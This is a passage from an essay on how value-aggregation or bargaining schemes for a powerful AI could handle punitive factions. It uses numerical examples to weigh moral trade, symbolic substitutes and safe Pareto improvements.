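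Cederborg's fanatics probably belong in that last group. A commenter suggested that people could ask for others to forget that they exist, so that nobody could want to hurt them. Cederborg replied that this wouldn't help, because the fanatics think it would be deeply unethical for an AI system to let any heretic go unpunished, including heretics they don't know about. The procedure also couldn't trick them with faked punishments if, like coherent extrapolated volition, it acts on what people would want if they were fully informed.

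However, some groups have accepted symbolic victories. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions counting coup, a practice among peoples of the North American Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. It worked as a substitute because the warrior's own community honoured the touch. Outsiders can't create that recognition for a faction just by offering it a ceremony.

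The substitute could also be unrelated to punishment. This would resemble what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. For example, someone who cares about animals might give more to the poor if someone who cares about poverty stops eating meat. A faction might likewise give up punishment in return for resources, as Steve does.

The animal lover and the poverty campaigner are both better off than if they had never met, but the majority would be better off if the faction didn't exist. Trade with a sincere faction is worthwhile once the faction exists and can do harm.

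### SPIs leave the punishment in the deal

A safe Pareto improvement makes failed bargaining less harmful, so it could help factions that want incompatible things but don't want to hurt each other. For instance, a religious group and a secular group that couldn't agree on a constitution might settle the matter by a simulated contest instead of a civil war.

It helps much less against a punitive faction, because most of the harm occurs when bargaining succeeds. Suppose talks fail one time in ten, and the majority and the faction bargain as equals, so a deal brings an 84% chance of the mild punishment. Compared with the good world, the majority loses 5.04 when talks succeed and 10.01 when they fail, or about 5.5 on average.

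The groups could agree that if talks fail, they will accept a 1.25% chance of the mild punishment instead of a 1% chance of the severe one. The faction likes these equally, and the majority would now lose only 0.075 if talks failed. But the majority's average loss would still be about 4.5, because the groups would agree on the mild punishment whenever talks succeeded.

The SPI preserves this result because it requires both groups to bargain as though failure were still as bad as before. If the majority treated the new, milder failure as its disagreement point, it would accept at most a 1.25% chance of the mild punishment. The faction's chance of getting its way would fall from 84% to 1.25%, so it would have no reason to agree to the change.

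### People are harder to bind than programs

The defences also require things that people can't easily do, such as adopting a new goal. Baumann concedes in a footnote that a whole society might be able to instil a somewhat arbitrary goal in its next generation if everyone agreed. This would come decades too late for the people now at risk, and it would require agreement that the factions lack.

Flags and holy books, which he suggests may already serve as surrogates, are poor ones by his own standards. Burning one needn't injure anybody, but an enemy who can burn a flag can still threaten lives, and may do both at once. People who care deeply about a flag may also respond to its burning with violence, which makes the flag another cause of conflict.

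Factions aren't single agents either. A leader may accept a staged punishment that some members think worthless, and those members can leave and form a stricter group. Partial acceptance would still help. Suppose nine-tenths of the 1% faction are content with a staged punishment and drop their other demands, which leaves a hard core of 0.1%. Under the weighted rule with a random-dictator baseline, the chance of the mild punishment falls from 3% to 0.14%. If the severe punishment is worth −1,000,000, that chance falls from certainty to 17%. But if the hard core then wins a larger concession than the moderates did, some moderates may wish they had held out, and new leaders may promise to hold out in future.

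Factions also cannot easily prove what they would have done under other rules, as an SPI may require, because nobody can rerun their internal debates. Handing the bargaining to software that everyone can inspect would make such claims easier to check, but somebody would still have to tell the software what the faction wants, and could exaggerate.
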